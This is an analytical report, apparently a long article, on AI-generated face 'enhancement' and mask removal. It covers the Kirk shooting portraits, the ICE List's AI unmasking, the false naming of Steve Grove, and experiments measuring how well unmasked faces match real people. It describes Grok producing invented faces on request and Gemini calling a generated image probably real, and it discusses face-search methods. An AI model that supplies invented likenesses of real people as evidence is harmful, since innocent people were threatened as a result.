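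S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to consider AI less biased or more reliable than a stranger online. Sundar was discussing false claims in general, but the same tendency could lead people to trust a portrait more when it carries a chatbot's name.

FOX 13 News found its watermark on AI-generated portraits that it had neither made nor distributed, presumably because someone had given the AI tool a genuine picture with the station's watermark on it. Viewers who relied on watermarks could therefore have mistaken a generated face for a news photograph.

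Other labels were easy to miss. ProjectConstitution admitted that "the video is AI but the Pics aren't", but only in comments below the post. Laura Loomer, a far-right influencer, posted the original screenshot together with two AI versions and asked whether anyone knew the man. The technology site Gizmodo judged that this gave her followers the impression all three were real. After the shooting at the White House Correspondents' dinner in April 2026, PolitiFact found users sharing an AI-edited version of the security video without saying that AI had altered it.

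Watermarks help fact-checkers and sceptical readers, who already know what a generative tool does to a face. If the picture had carried a plainer label stating that a computer had invented the face, it would at least have been hard to post with the words "much clearer image". Grok could also have declined to redraw a suspect's face.

### How an invented face became evidence for the wrong man

Authorities released Robinson's booking photograph on 12 September, and people began comparing it with the generated faces. In one TikTok video, the creator compared the two side by side, looking at the mouth, chin, nose, lips and face shape, and concluded that they showed different people. Gizmodo, which dates the video to 13 September (PolitiFact says the 12th), reported that it had 1.4 million views. X accounts with large followings made the same argument about the mouth, and DW found others that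 cited the ears.

The sunglasses covered the eyes, but the camera had recorded these features, though coarsely. Atkinson found that the AI edits had changed the shape of the nose and lips. The users were pointing to real differences between two pictures, but the software had created at least some of them.

A mismatch between an AI-generated portrait and the arrested man is very weak evidence that police have the wrong man, even before anyone works out which features the tool changed. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a generated portrait looks clearly unlike the man it depicts 90% of the time, and clearly unlike any other man 99% of the time. A clear difference then multiplies the odds of a mistaken arrest by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If the odds were 1 to 20 beforehand, they become 1.1 to 20, which raises the probability from 4.8% to 5.2%. A mismatch would be strong evidence only if the tool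 usually produced a good likeness.

Someone who doubted the arrest should have compared the booking photograph with the FBI's originals. Even that could not have settled much, because the originals were grainy and the man in them wore a cap and sunglasses. The TikTok comparison was worthless, but that doesn't prove that Robinson is the man in the stairwell. Prosecutors have to prove that as part of their case. Utah County's *Formal Charges Filed Against Tyler Robinson in the Charlie Kirk Shooting Case* (2025) announced a charge of aggravated murder on 16 September.

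Features invented by AI had started conspiracy theories before. According to Gizmodo, after Will Smith slapped Chris Rock at the 2022 Academy Awards, people used AI to enlarge television screenshots. The software added what looked like a pad to Rock's cheek, and some viewers decided the slap had been staged.

A related problem, which researchers call the "liar's dividend", is the ease with which people can dismiss genuine recordings as fake once convincing fakes are common. In this case, some people claimed that the video of the shooting itself was AI-generated, but Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, whose company analysed several of the videos, found no sign of manipulation, according to *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an AFP report published by eNCA. The people comparing mouths instead accepted a fake as genuine, then doubted the arrest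 because a genuine photograph didn't match it.

AFP also debunked AI-enhanced footage of the suspect, according to a later AFP fact check, *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* (Roley, 2026).

### Effects that remain unknown

By the evening of 11 September, officials had received more than 7,000 tips and leads and conducted some 200 interviews. They have not said how many tips, if any, came from people who had seen a generated face. During the search, Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who heads the Future Policing Institute, told FOX 13 News that the pictures would waste the FBI's resources and bring in false information. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images Spread Misinformation in Kirk Murder Investigation* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the pictures complicated the investigation, but its summary is AI-generated and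 gives no example.

Several innocent people suffered, though no published account traces their treatment to a generated portrait. *Photo Does NOT Show Tyler Robinson, Charlie Kirk Shooting Suspect* (Thompson, 2025) describes a local political organiser whom someone linked to the blurred security-camera pictures. A retired corrections deputy had to leave home because he has the same name as Robinson's father, according to Police1's *Utah sheriff who helped coordinate Charlie Kirk shooting suspect’s surrender*. CBS News counted ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect and discussed the altered photographs separately, but *Computer, Enhance* mistakenly treats the ten posts as ten invented faces.

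It is also unclear whether Robinson's parents saw the portrait that their county's sheriff posted. The charging documents refer to photographs that law enforcement released, and News From The States (2025) reports that investigators from the same sheriff's office interviewed the parents.

Bueermann also worried that people might not call if the man they suspected did not look like the widely shared AI version. Nobody can count those people from the FBI's records, because they never contacted the FBI.

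## Masked federal agents given faces (2025–2026)

In 2025 and 2026, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, often wore masks during raids, and US officials withheld names. Some people used AI unmasking to identify the agents. One activist group said that volunteers checked each result before it published a name. After an ICE agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, social-media users attached a name to an AI-generated face without any visible check, and two uninvolved men received threats.

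### The ICE List

Dominick Skinner, an Irishman living in the Netherlands, founded the ICE List in June 2025. According to The Irish Times' *Irish man risks US retaliation for unmasking thousands of Ice officers online* (2026), he was responding to Kristi Noem, then the US secretary of homeland security, who had threatened on X to arrest any American who identified an ICE agent online. Skinner replied that he wasn't in the US and invited people to send him the names.

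Ng's Politico article *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* describes the group's process for identifying masked agents. An AI tool completes the face in a screenshot from a raid video. Volunteers search public photographs for similar faces, then check the results by another process before the site names anyone. Skinner would not say which model the tool uses. In *Reverse Palantir* (2026), Manríquez adds that a partner organisation runs the software.

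Skinner told Ng that his experts could "reveal a face using AI" if at least 35% of it was visible. He estimated that the group had publicly identified at least 20 officials who wore masks in the recordings. He said about 60% of the AI-generated results and face searches led to the wrong person's social-media profile.

The 35% figure measures how much of the face is visible, but not which part. The visible part might be the eyes and brows, or it might be a cheek, an ear and part of the chin, which would probably give a face recognition system much less to work with. The tool generates the rest. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* was sceptical of the claim, although its writer also thought that people who feel unsafe showing their faces at work are in the wrong business. Skinner was more accurate when he described the output to Ng as the tool's best guess.

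A guess at a masked face can still lead to the right person, because the search also uses the visible eyes and brow. Measuring how often this happens requires a controlled test, such as the one Cooper and Farid ran. Skinner's 60% figure is weaker evidence, because the group would have counted a wrong profile as a success if a volunteer accepted it. ICE did not comment on whether the published identifications were accurate.

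The list's reliability therefore depends on the check. Suppose the searches found 20 right people and 30 wrong ones, which matches Skinner's 60%, and the volunteers never rejected a right one.

| Wrong matches the check catches | Wrong people named | Share of published names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 27 of 30 | 3 | 13% (3 of 23) |
| 15 of 30 | 15 | 43% (15 of 35) |
| None | 30 | 60% (30 of 50) |

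Skinner has said little about what the check involves. Ara's *The activist who exposes US immigration agents* mentions a review of social media, among other things. Such a review would be enough to rule out, for example, a dentist in another state, and a picture of someone in an ICE uniform would support a match. Comparing the profile photograph with the AI-generated face would not help confirm a match, because the search selected the profile for its resemblance to that face.

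The hardest mistake to catch would be mistaking an agent for a lookalike who also works for ICE. The lookalike would pass the employment check, but that does not show he was the man in the video. This matters because the site not only lists employees but also links agents to particular raids and vehicles, in a searchable wiki its volunteers launched in November 2025, according to *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (2026), also by Manríquez.

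Most of the names on the ICE List did not come from AI. When Ng wrote, the list had more than 100 names, and Skinner attributed about 20 of them to unmasking. By January 2026 the group had about 2,000 names. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) employee then leaked the details of about 4,500 more people, including support staff. Volunteers also sent in hotel guest lists and the names that baristas wrote on agents' coffee cups. In October 2026 another organisation published records on more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors. The ICE List said it would add enforcement personnel from those files only after confirming them.

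A staff record is much better evidence that someone works for the department than an AI-generated portrait is. But it can't show who was behind a mask on a given day, and some of the records published in October were old.

### The argument over naming officers

Skinner argues that officers who use force in public should be held accountable, and that this is impossible with masked officers unless people know their names. Ara reports that the agents rarely wear any other identification. Skinner told the newspaper that volunteers used to file public-records requests to learn who had made an arrest, but that the authorities no longer release agents' names. He wants communities to refuse service to the people on the list for now, and he hopes to give the data to US lawmakers in 2028. His volunteers have also sent photographs and videos to New York's attorney general.

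Skinner told Ng that he believes in "public shaming and public accountability", not public justice. ICE spokesperson Tanya Roman replied that the masks "are for safety, not secrecy" and that such lists threaten officers' lives. She said activists like these were the reason officers and their families were increasingly being assaulted. Skinner denies that his work has led to attacks.

Accounts differ on how much the site discloses. Skinner says it publishes names without addresses or contact details. *Meet the Irishman Exposing ICE From Amsterdam*, an interview by Manríquez, notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of Skinner's main critics, conceded in a press release that the site leaves out home addresses. But The Irish Times reports that some profiles include addresses and phone numbers. The difference may matter less than it seems, since Skinner admitted to Ng that a name is enough to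 find the other details.

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a bill that would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or an immigration operation. A spokesperson told Ng that the senator opposes the public's use of face recognition on ICE officers but supports its use by police. Ng describes Skinner's project as legal under existing US law, while The Irish Times says that releasing agents' personal details is a federal crime and that police have arrested several people for it. Ng may be referring to names and The Irish Times to home addresses.

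Some people who wanted officers to be identifiable still objected to the method. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, co-sponsored a bill to make ICE officials identify themselves clearly, but an aide told Ng that Peters had "serious concerns" about the reliability, safety and privacy of face recognition, whoever uses it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called searching with an artificial image "a rather unreliable application of the technology". He did not object to people identifying officers on duty. He thought that letting people remove their personal information from the internet would protect officers better than masks or a ban on naming them.

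The accountability argument only supports publishing the correct name. A wrong name exposes a stranger to the anger meant for the officer, who stays anonymous, so anyone who accepts the argument has more reason than most to worry about the 60%. A legible badge number would serve the same purpose without guessing at a face.

### Renee Good and the name Steve Grove

Just after 9:30 a.m. on 7 January 2026, an ICE agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, as she started to drive away from federal agents. Bystanders filmed the shooting. The agent wore a mask throughout, and X users began asking Grok to remove it from images.

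In *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting* (2026), Duke, the editor of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, traced the unmasked pictures to screenshots from a video. One user had written, "I asked Grok to remove his mask." Duke looked for footage of the agent without a mask and found none. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact check, describes several versions, in which the man points with one hand, smiles, or holds his phone with both hands.

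Other posts did not mention AI. One asked whether anyone had seen "this guy", and another told readers to call the Minneapolis police. A single post could reach more than a million views, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026). When Gizmodo asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about one of the pictures, it said the picture was probably a real photograph. Gemini can detect an invisible watermark that Google's tools add, but another company's tool made this picture. Checking the portrait with a chatbot could therefore have made a reader more confident in it.

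By late that evening, someone had attached a name to the face. *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (Thompson, 2026) describes a Facebook post that showed an AI-generated picture, demanded that the county prosecutor charge "Steve Grove", and gave a phone number to call.

Thompson could not establish where the name came from. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reports that Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation, thought users had probably put the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong man. Gizmodo also thought people seemed to be getting false matches from face recognition. Tuquero's findings fit this explanation, because a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, is named Steven Grove and resembles the man in the generated pictures. A search for similar faces would be expected to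 find someone like him, wherever he was that morning. But DiResta and Gizmodo inferred that a search had taken place from its apparent result. Gizmodo suggested another possible source for the name, the chief executive of the Minnesota Star Tribune, who is also named Steve Grove.

Steven Grove woke on 8 January to find accusations all over his Facebook pages. "I never go by 'Steve,'" he told the Springfield Daily Citizen, in remarks quoted in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. He added that he did not live in Minnesota or work for ICE, and that he had "20 inches of hair". He told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. He had spent the day of the shooting at his shop or at home.

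Hillis reports threats against him and his family, and damage to his business's reputation. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. He described the experience on his shop's page.

In his newsletter, which Hillis quotes, the newspaper executive, Grove, described himself as the target of a disinformation campaign. One post read "Let's find his address and whole history", and thousands more followed, many of them harsher. Users accused the newspaper of covering up the truth, even after reputable outlets had named the real agent. An X account with more than 155,000 followers claimed that Grove and his newspaper shared responsibility for the shooting.

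The Minnesota Star Tribune said it was monitoring what it believed to be a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". The published details don't show whether anyone coordinated it, because many angry people copying the same viral post could have produced a similar result.

The two men lived in different states and had little in common except their name. Once people had the name, they could search for it instead of the face, so the executive became a target whether or not he looked like the portrait. Correcting the picture by then would have done little to help him.

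### How reporters found the agent's name

Reporters identified the agent from officials' statements and court documents, without seeing his face. On the day of the shooting, Noem said that a vehicle had dragged the same agent the previous June. A DHS spokesperson confirmed that she meant a case in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the documents in that case named the injured officer as Jonathan Ross, according to an Associated Press report in MPR News' *ICE officer who shot Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis has served decades* (2026). Vice President JD Vance also described the earlier incident, and Tuquero found that the details matched the court filing.

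The Intercept (2026) credits the Minnesota Star Tribune, which users accused of protecting the shooter, with publishing his name first. The newspaper relied on a person with knowledge of the case and verified the information with court documents (*Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis*, 2026). Gizmodo had updated its article with the name by 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on 8 January, about thirty hours after the shooting.

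DHS refused to confirm the name to Gizmodo and said the newspaper should delete its story. But officials had already described an unusual injury in a case with a public court file, so any other news organisation could still check whether the case led to the same man.

In October 2026 Good's family filed two lawsuits against the US government, ICE agents and other officials, as FOX 9's *Renee Good shooting* (2026) reports.

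### Alex Pretti and the headless agent

On 24 January 2026, Border Patrol agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse, in Minneapolis. People soon knew who he was, and the dispute was about what he had done. Noem said he had been "brandishing" a weapon. Video showed that he had a handgun but never took it out of its holster, according to OPB's *DHS keeps making false claims about people* (2026).

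After DHS released a photograph of the gun it had confiscated, social-media users again turned to AI tools, sharpening blurry video to try to match the weapon. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat explained in CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) that the tools produced sharp, detailed pictures of a weapon that did not match the original. Another enhanced frame, which a senator displayed in the Senate, showed an agent with no head. A broadcaster also showed a portrait of Pretti in which AI had changed his appearance.

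Nobody was using these pictures to find a name, so they could not lead people to the wrong man, but their invented details could still mislead people about the event. The missing head was less dangerous than the crisp but incorrect gun, because viewers who notice a missing head know that something is wrong with the picture. Someone who trusted the image of the gun could conclude that DHS had photographed a different weapon, much as TikTok users had concluded from invented mouths that police had arrested the wrong man for killing Charlie Kirk.

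The Senate display also gave people who preferred not to believe the real video an excuse to say that the footage of the killing was AI-generated, since they could point to the missing head. This is the liar's dividend with a better pretext than usual, because the sceptics would be right about the displayed picture, even though the recording it came from still showed what the camera had captured. The portrait invited similar doubt, since viewers who learn that a broadcaster has shown a real man with altered looks have some reason to wonder about its other pictures.

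The evidence that agents had shot Pretti was in the original video, and sharpening one frame could not add to it. The senator could have made the same point with the blurry frame.

Such doubts do not seem to have saved the official account. In an essay on the lessons of Minneapolis, the free-expression group PEN America argues that bystander video, local reporting and forensic analysis quickly discredited the government's false claims about Good and Pretti. The essay also says the official White House account posted a digitally altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil-rights lawyer arrested at a protest, that darkened her skin and made her appear to be crying. Altered pictures came from both sides of the dispute, so anyone who wanted to distrust an inconvenient recording could cite an example.

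### The check between a face and a name

The ICE List, the people who posted about Grove, and the Minnesota Star Tribune all tried to name someone whose face was hidden, but they differed in what they did before publishing.

| Who named someone | Starting point | Check before publishing | What the check could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE List, for masked agents | A face completed by AI | Volunteers reviewed social media and other information | People whose work or location ruled them out |
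| Posts naming Steve Grove | Probably a search with an invented face | None visible | Nothing |
| The Minnesota Star Tribune | A person with knowledge of the case | Court documents | A source who had the wrong officer |

Steven Grove's case shows how a check can fail if it looks only for details that fit. Tuquero reports that Grove had retired from the Army National Guard in 2023 after 23 years. He also sold guns for a living. A volunteer who already suspected him could have read both facts as support, although they are true of many men who have never worked for ICE. It would have been more useful to find out where he was on the morning of 7 January, starting with a call to the shop in Springfield.

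The ICE List's check would probably have ruled out that name if the volunteers looked for reasons to reject a match. It would be less likely to rule out another ICE agent with similar eyes. To avoid that mistake, the volunteers would need evidence placing the named agent at the raid, such as an arrest report or a witness who knew him. The court documents about Ross provided a similar link, because they recorded an incident that officials had already tied to the agent who shot Good.

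A simpler check would have been enough for the enhanced frame of Pretti's killing, because nobody used it to name anyone. Comparing it with the original video before taking it to the Senate could have shown that the tool had removed the agent's head.

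## An experiment on removing masks with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (2026)

After social-media users falsely named Steve Grove, Cooper and Farid, both now at Dartmouth College, ran a controlled test of AI unmasking on people whose real faces are on record. This is better evidence than the ICE List's estimate of its own errors. They released their paper in March 2026 and last revised it in December. They gave covered faces to three commercial chatbots, measured how closely the results resembled the real people, and concluded that AI unmasking is not suitable for identifying anyone. Their figures support this conclusion for a search of the whole internet. For a search of a few thousand people, its suitability depends on how often an AI-unmasked face matches a stranger, which they did not measure.

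### The faces and the tools

The largest set has one photograph each of 400 people, half of them women, with 100 people from each of four groups (Black, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian). The eyes are in the same position in every picture, so a program could delete everything below the bridge of the nose. Another set has two photographs each of 100 people, taken in different places and lighting. These pairs show how high two ordinary pictures of the same person score for similarity. The last set has 91 US senators who served between 2019 and 2021, each shown in a news photograph wearing a real mask and in an official portrait without one.

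Cooper and Farid used software to send the pictures to ChatGPT and Gemini. Grok doesn't allow this for image editing, so they used its website, completed 80 of the 400 half-faces and left out the senators. They asked for an image of the full face in the half-face prompt, and for a realistic reconstruction of the features beneath a medical mask in the senator prompt. In both prompts, they said the request was for academic research.

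They then scored each result against a real photograph with ArcFace, and repeated the main comparisons with a newer face recognition system called AdaFace.

| Pictures compared | Average ArcFace score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Two people of the same gender and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Half-face completed by ChatGPT, and the original | 0.34 | 0.10 |
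| Half-face completed by Gemini, and the original | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Half-face completed by Grok, and the original | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Senator unmasked by ChatGPT, and the portrait | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Senator unmasked by Gemini, and the portrait | 0.37 | 0.09 |

All the AI-made faces scored between real same-person pairs and real different-person pairs. On the half-faces, Gemini's and Grok's images scored about two standard deviations below an ordinary same-person pair, and ChatGPT's about four. AdaFace gave similar gaps.

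In the half-face test, the original photograph has the same pose and lighting as the half-face cut from it, which probably raises the scores. But deleting the lower face may leave the tool with even less information than a close-fitting mask would. The senators' pictures avoid both problems. Gemini averaged 0.52 on the half-faces and 0.37 on the senators, while ChatGPT averaged 0.34 and 0.41, so the half-face scores did not predict which tool would do better on real masks.

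### A hundred versions of one senator

Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times to see how much the results varied. The scores against the senator's portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42. Gemini's ranged from 0.21 to 0.36, with an average of 0.28.

With a threshold of 0.4, the same photograph would match the right person on some of ChatGPT's attempts and on none of Gemini's. A user who gets no match can try again, but each new portrait means another search that could turn up a stranger.

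The repeats had a standard deviation of 0.05 for ChatGPT, compared with 0.16 across all the senators. The result seems to depend more on who is behind the mask than on which attempt the user gets, although the repeats cover only one senator. When an agent is unknown, nobody can tell in advance whether the tool draws his kind of face well.

### From scores to names

To see what the scores would mean for someone trying to match a face, Cooper and Farid used pairs of strangers from the 400 photographs to set thresholds for five false match rates. They then applied these thresholds to the senators' faces from ChatGPT and Gemini combined. The non-match rate never exceeded 0.005% for two ordinary photographs of one person, but it was much higher for the AI-unmasked faces.

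The last two columns below are calculated from the ArcFace figures in those results, assuming a gallery of 20,000 different people that includes the person pictured.

| False match rate | Non-match rate, ArcFace | Non-match rate, AdaFace | Wrong names expected | Share of returned names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 20 | 4% |
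| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% | 2 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 33.8% | 0.2 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 44.5% | 0.02 | 96% |

In the middle row, the false match rate is 1 in 10,000, so a search of 20,000 people should return about two wrong names. If the right person is in the gallery, the system finds them 71.4% of the time, so roughly one in four of the names returned is right (0.714 of 2.714 on average). If the person isn't in the gallery, every name returned is wrong.

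At the strictest threshold, shown in the bottom row, about half the searches return no name, but any name returned is almost certainly right. An unreliable portrait could still provide a usable lead under those conditions.

Suppose the gallery is the internet, and a search covers a billion public photographs, each of a different person. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, the search would return about 1,000 strangers, and it would include the right person only 47.7% of the time. About one in 2,100 of the names returned would be right. A user would look at the top of the list first, which improves the odds. If the scores are normally distributed, even at the extremes, the right person would come first in about one search in five. In the other four, a stranger who resembles the portrait would come first, and nothing would show the user that it is the wrong person.

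### What the strictest rates rest on

The experiment was too small to observe a rate of one in a million, because 400 faces make at most 79,800 pairs. Cooper and Farid instead fitted a bell curve to the strangers' scores and took the thresholds from its tail. The non-match rates also seem to come from a fitted curve, since some are as low as 0.0001%, while a single miss among the 100 same-person pairs would be 1%. Real populations contain siblings and lookalikes, who may produce more high scores than a bell curve predicts.

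A larger gap is that the experiment did not test how often an AI-unmasked senator's face matches someone else's portrait. It tested only how often the face fails to match the senator's own portrait, and all the strangers' scores came from pairs of real photographs. If the actual false match rate for generated faces were 100 times the nominal one, the expected number of wrong names per search in the bottom row of the table would rise from 0.02 to 2, and the share of right names would fall from 96% to 19%.

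A tool that fills in the hidden half of a face with common features may produce a face that resembles many people, or the invented mouth may suit the real eyes so badly that the result resembles nobody.

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, tested 152 recognition programs for NIST on 6.2 million pictures, using software to draw masks on photographs of travellers. When only one of the two pictures had a mask, most programs made slightly fewer false matches than usual. When both had masks, most made 10 to 100 times as many as usual at the same threshold. A search with an AI-unmasked face is closer to the one-mask case, because the gallery pictures are real, and that is mildly reassuring. But the result may not carry over, because a recognition program will treat a drawn mouth as part of the face.

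The false match rate at a given threshold can also differ between groups of people, even when all the pictures are real. Pararajasingham (2026) found this in *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* after setting thresholds on one group and testing them on another.

Cooper and Farid already have the images to test how often AI-unmasked faces match the wrong people. Comparing each of the 182 AI-unmasked faces with the portraits of the other 90 senators would give 16,380 comparisons between different people. That is too few to test the strictest thresholds, but enough to check whether about 16 pass the 1-in-1,000 threshold, as expected.

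### How much comes from the visible half

On the fitted curves, an AI-unmasked picture of a senator paired with the senator's own portrait would outscore a random pair of strangers about 99 times in 100, far above chance. The unmasked pictures therefore contain information about who the senators are, but the tools may not have added any of it, because the eyes and brow were already visible in the masked photographs.

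The experiment lacks a comparison between the masked photographs and the portraits. If the masked photographs already averaged 0.41, ChatGPT made no difference to the match. If they averaged 0.2, it improved the match considerably, and if they averaged 0.5, it made the match worse.

One model in Pararajasingham's experiment used only the region around the eyes. Given a masked face, it scored a same-person pair above a pair of strangers 92% of the time, compared with 89% for a similar model that used the whole picture. But at a false match rate of 1%, the eyes-only model accepted just 8.5% of the same-person pairs. The test had only 47 such pairs, from nine people, but it shows that a system can tell most same-person pairs from most pairs of strangers and still be nearly useless when false matches must be rare.

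Other researchers have run the comparison that Cooper and Farid left out, using purpose-built unmasking tools. In *Learning Representations for Masked Facial Recovery*, Randhawa, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a network on pairs of pictures, one with a mask drawn on and one without, and penalised it whenever ArcFace scored the restored face as unlike the real one. The restored faces matched better than the masked pictures did, including on a second recognition system not used in training. However, most of the evidence comes from masks drawn by software, and the test set of real masks had only 209 pictures of 64 people.

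Results with other tools were less consistent. In *Masked Face Recognition with Generative-to-Discriminative Representations*, Ge, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested combinations of four inpainting tools and four recognition systems on 6,000 pairs of faces with drawn masks. At least one combination did worse than its recognition system alone did on the masked pictures.

On real masks, inpainting hardly helped. ArcFace, comparing the masked photographs directly, judged 72.35% of pairs correctly; guessing would get half right. A system that filled in the face first, then used a recogniser trained on filled-in faces, got 72.55%. Both kinds of system score much higher on drawn masks, which is a reason to trust the senators' results over the half-face results in Cooper and Farid's experiment.

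The senators' fame may also have affected the results, as Cooper and Farid acknowledge. A model trained on thousands of news photographs may reproduce a senator's actual mouth because it has effectively learned that face. This would make the tools look better than they are, since few photographs of an ordinary immigration agent are likely to be in the training data. The other main weakness is the lack of a masked baseline, which makes it impossible to say how much of any score to credit to the tool.

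### Recognising a masked face without redrawing it

Mask-aware recognition compares the visible part of a masked face with a known photograph, without generating the hidden part. Ngan and colleagues outline a method in which the software detects whether a face is masked. For an uncovered face, it makes two templates, one of the whole face and one of the region around the eyes. For a masked face, it makes only the eye template and compares it with the eye template from the known photograph.

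Developers began adapting face recognition programs to masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By November 2020, the most accurate programs in NIST's test failed to match 2.4% to 5% of masked travellers with their earlier, unmasked photographs, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Without masks, they failed to match 0.3% to 0.5%. With the highest masks, which hid about 70% of the face, the most accurate programs failed to match about 5%.

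That makes the ICE List founder's claim about needing 35% of a face more plausible, at least with a good photograph and a good matching program. But the travellers were cooperating and mostly looking at the camera, unlike an agent in a raid video. Some programs that were excellent on uncovered faces failed to match 10% to 40% of masked ones. For the median newer program, failures rose about sixfold when the mask left the nose uncovered and about thirtyfold when it reached nearly to the eyes.

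*Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines face recognition for airport security. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a standard network was 80.9% accurate on masked faces. A version trained on data in which 15% of faces wore masks was 90.1% accurate, and it was almost as accurate as the standard network on uncovered faces (99.06% against 99.11%).

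At the same false match rate, Cooper and Farid's AI-unmasked senators matched 71.4% of the time. The pictures are too different to conclude that redrawing the face is worse than leaving the mask on. In the real-mask test by Ge and colleagues, ArcFace working directly on masked photographs missed 81.6% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 100, compared with only 8.1% for Cooper and Farid's AI-unmasked senators at the same rate. A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same photographs, and 91 senators would be a small sample for it. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Face Recognition Challenge*, assembled a masked test set of about 7,000 people.

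Cooper and Farid argue that mask-aware recognition does not apply to cases like the Minneapolis shooting, because it matches a masked face against a database of known people and nobody knew who the agent was. This is only partly convincing. A face search on an AI-unmasked portrait also relies on a database of known faces, and a mask-aware system could search the same database with the original photograph. The argument is stronger when people post the portrait and hope that somebody recognises the man, since human viewers then have a whole face to look at.

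Access is probably the more practical difference. Anyone can ask a chatbot to remove a mask, while the programs that NIST tested are mostly commercial products. Someone with only a public face search engine could still upload the masked photograph and check the matches before asking a chatbot to generate the covered part of the face.

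## Tests of whether enhancement helps face recognition software (2025–2026)

A blurred picture of a face retains more information than a picture of a masked one, so enhancing it might help face recognition software. Two teams tested this in late 2025 and got opposite results. Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) reported in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* that a generative tool raised the share of photographs that the software matched from 29.1% to 84.5%. Norman and Farid (2025) found in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* that restoring every picture lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 77.8%.

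Much of the conflict comes from how bad the original photographs were. Neither team measured how often the software matches an enhanced face to a stranger when the right person isn't in the collection, which is the error an innocent person has most reason to fear.

### A gain of 55 points

Ugail and colleagues took two photographs each of 3,000 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of web pictures of well-known people. They damaged one photograph of each person in seven ways. Flux.1 Kontext, a diffusion model with an add-on for faces, then redrew each damaged copy with a prompt to preserve the person's identity. They used ArcFace to compare each result with the person's other photograph and counted a similarity of at least 75% as a match.

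| Damage | Matched before | Matched after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Colour shift | 85.7% | 100% |
| Photographed off a screen | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Motion blur | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 9.5% | 81.0% |
| Gaussian (out-of-focus) blur | 4.8% | 90.5% |
| Repeated JPEG compression | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging | 0% | 71.4% |

The overall averages include the undamaged photographs, which enhancement could not help. Without them, the rates in the table average 21.1% before enhancement and 82.3% after, so the tool helped more with damaged photographs than the overall averages suggest.

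Every rate in the table is a whole number of twenty-firsts (4.8% is 1/21 and 52.4% is 11/21). Groups of 21 people would produce that pattern, but it would be extremely unlikely with 3,000 people. The breakdown may therefore rest on far fewer faces than the paper describes, in which case the reported margin of error, 54.1 to 56.7 points, is much too narrow. The 75% threshold may also be on a different scale from cosine similarity. Cooper and Farid found an average ArcFace score of 0.71 for two ordinary photographs of one person, so a cosine threshold of 0.75 should reject many undamaged pairs, yet none failed here.

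Shrinking a picture to between a third and a sixth of its size and enlarging it again does not destroy the face, so a match rate of zero before enhancement suggests that the threshold was too strict for blurry pictures. Lowering the threshold would also have produced more matches, though with more false ones. Ugail and colleagues describe no comparisons between different people that would show whether lowering the threshold or enhancing the pictures works better. They report that 98.1% of matches after enhancement were correct but do not explain where the wrong ones came from.

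Dubai Police funded the research, and three of the five researchers work there. The researchers acknowledge that they used artificial damage and only one recognition system, and that real evidence usually has several kinds of damage at once.

### A line-up of six faces

Norman and Farid used CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 491,000 web pictures of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. For each starting photograph, their program finds the five most similar pictures of other people and adds another picture of the right person. The recognition system ranks these six by similarity to the starting photograph and succeeds if the right person comes first, which would happen one time in six by chance. The test is difficult because the other five pictures are such close matches.

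The researchers then altered the line-up pictures with three tools. NextFace builds a 3D model of the head to show the face from the front. CFR-GAN redraws the face from the front and fills in covered parts, and CodeFormer sharpens the result.

| Treatment of the line-up pictures | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
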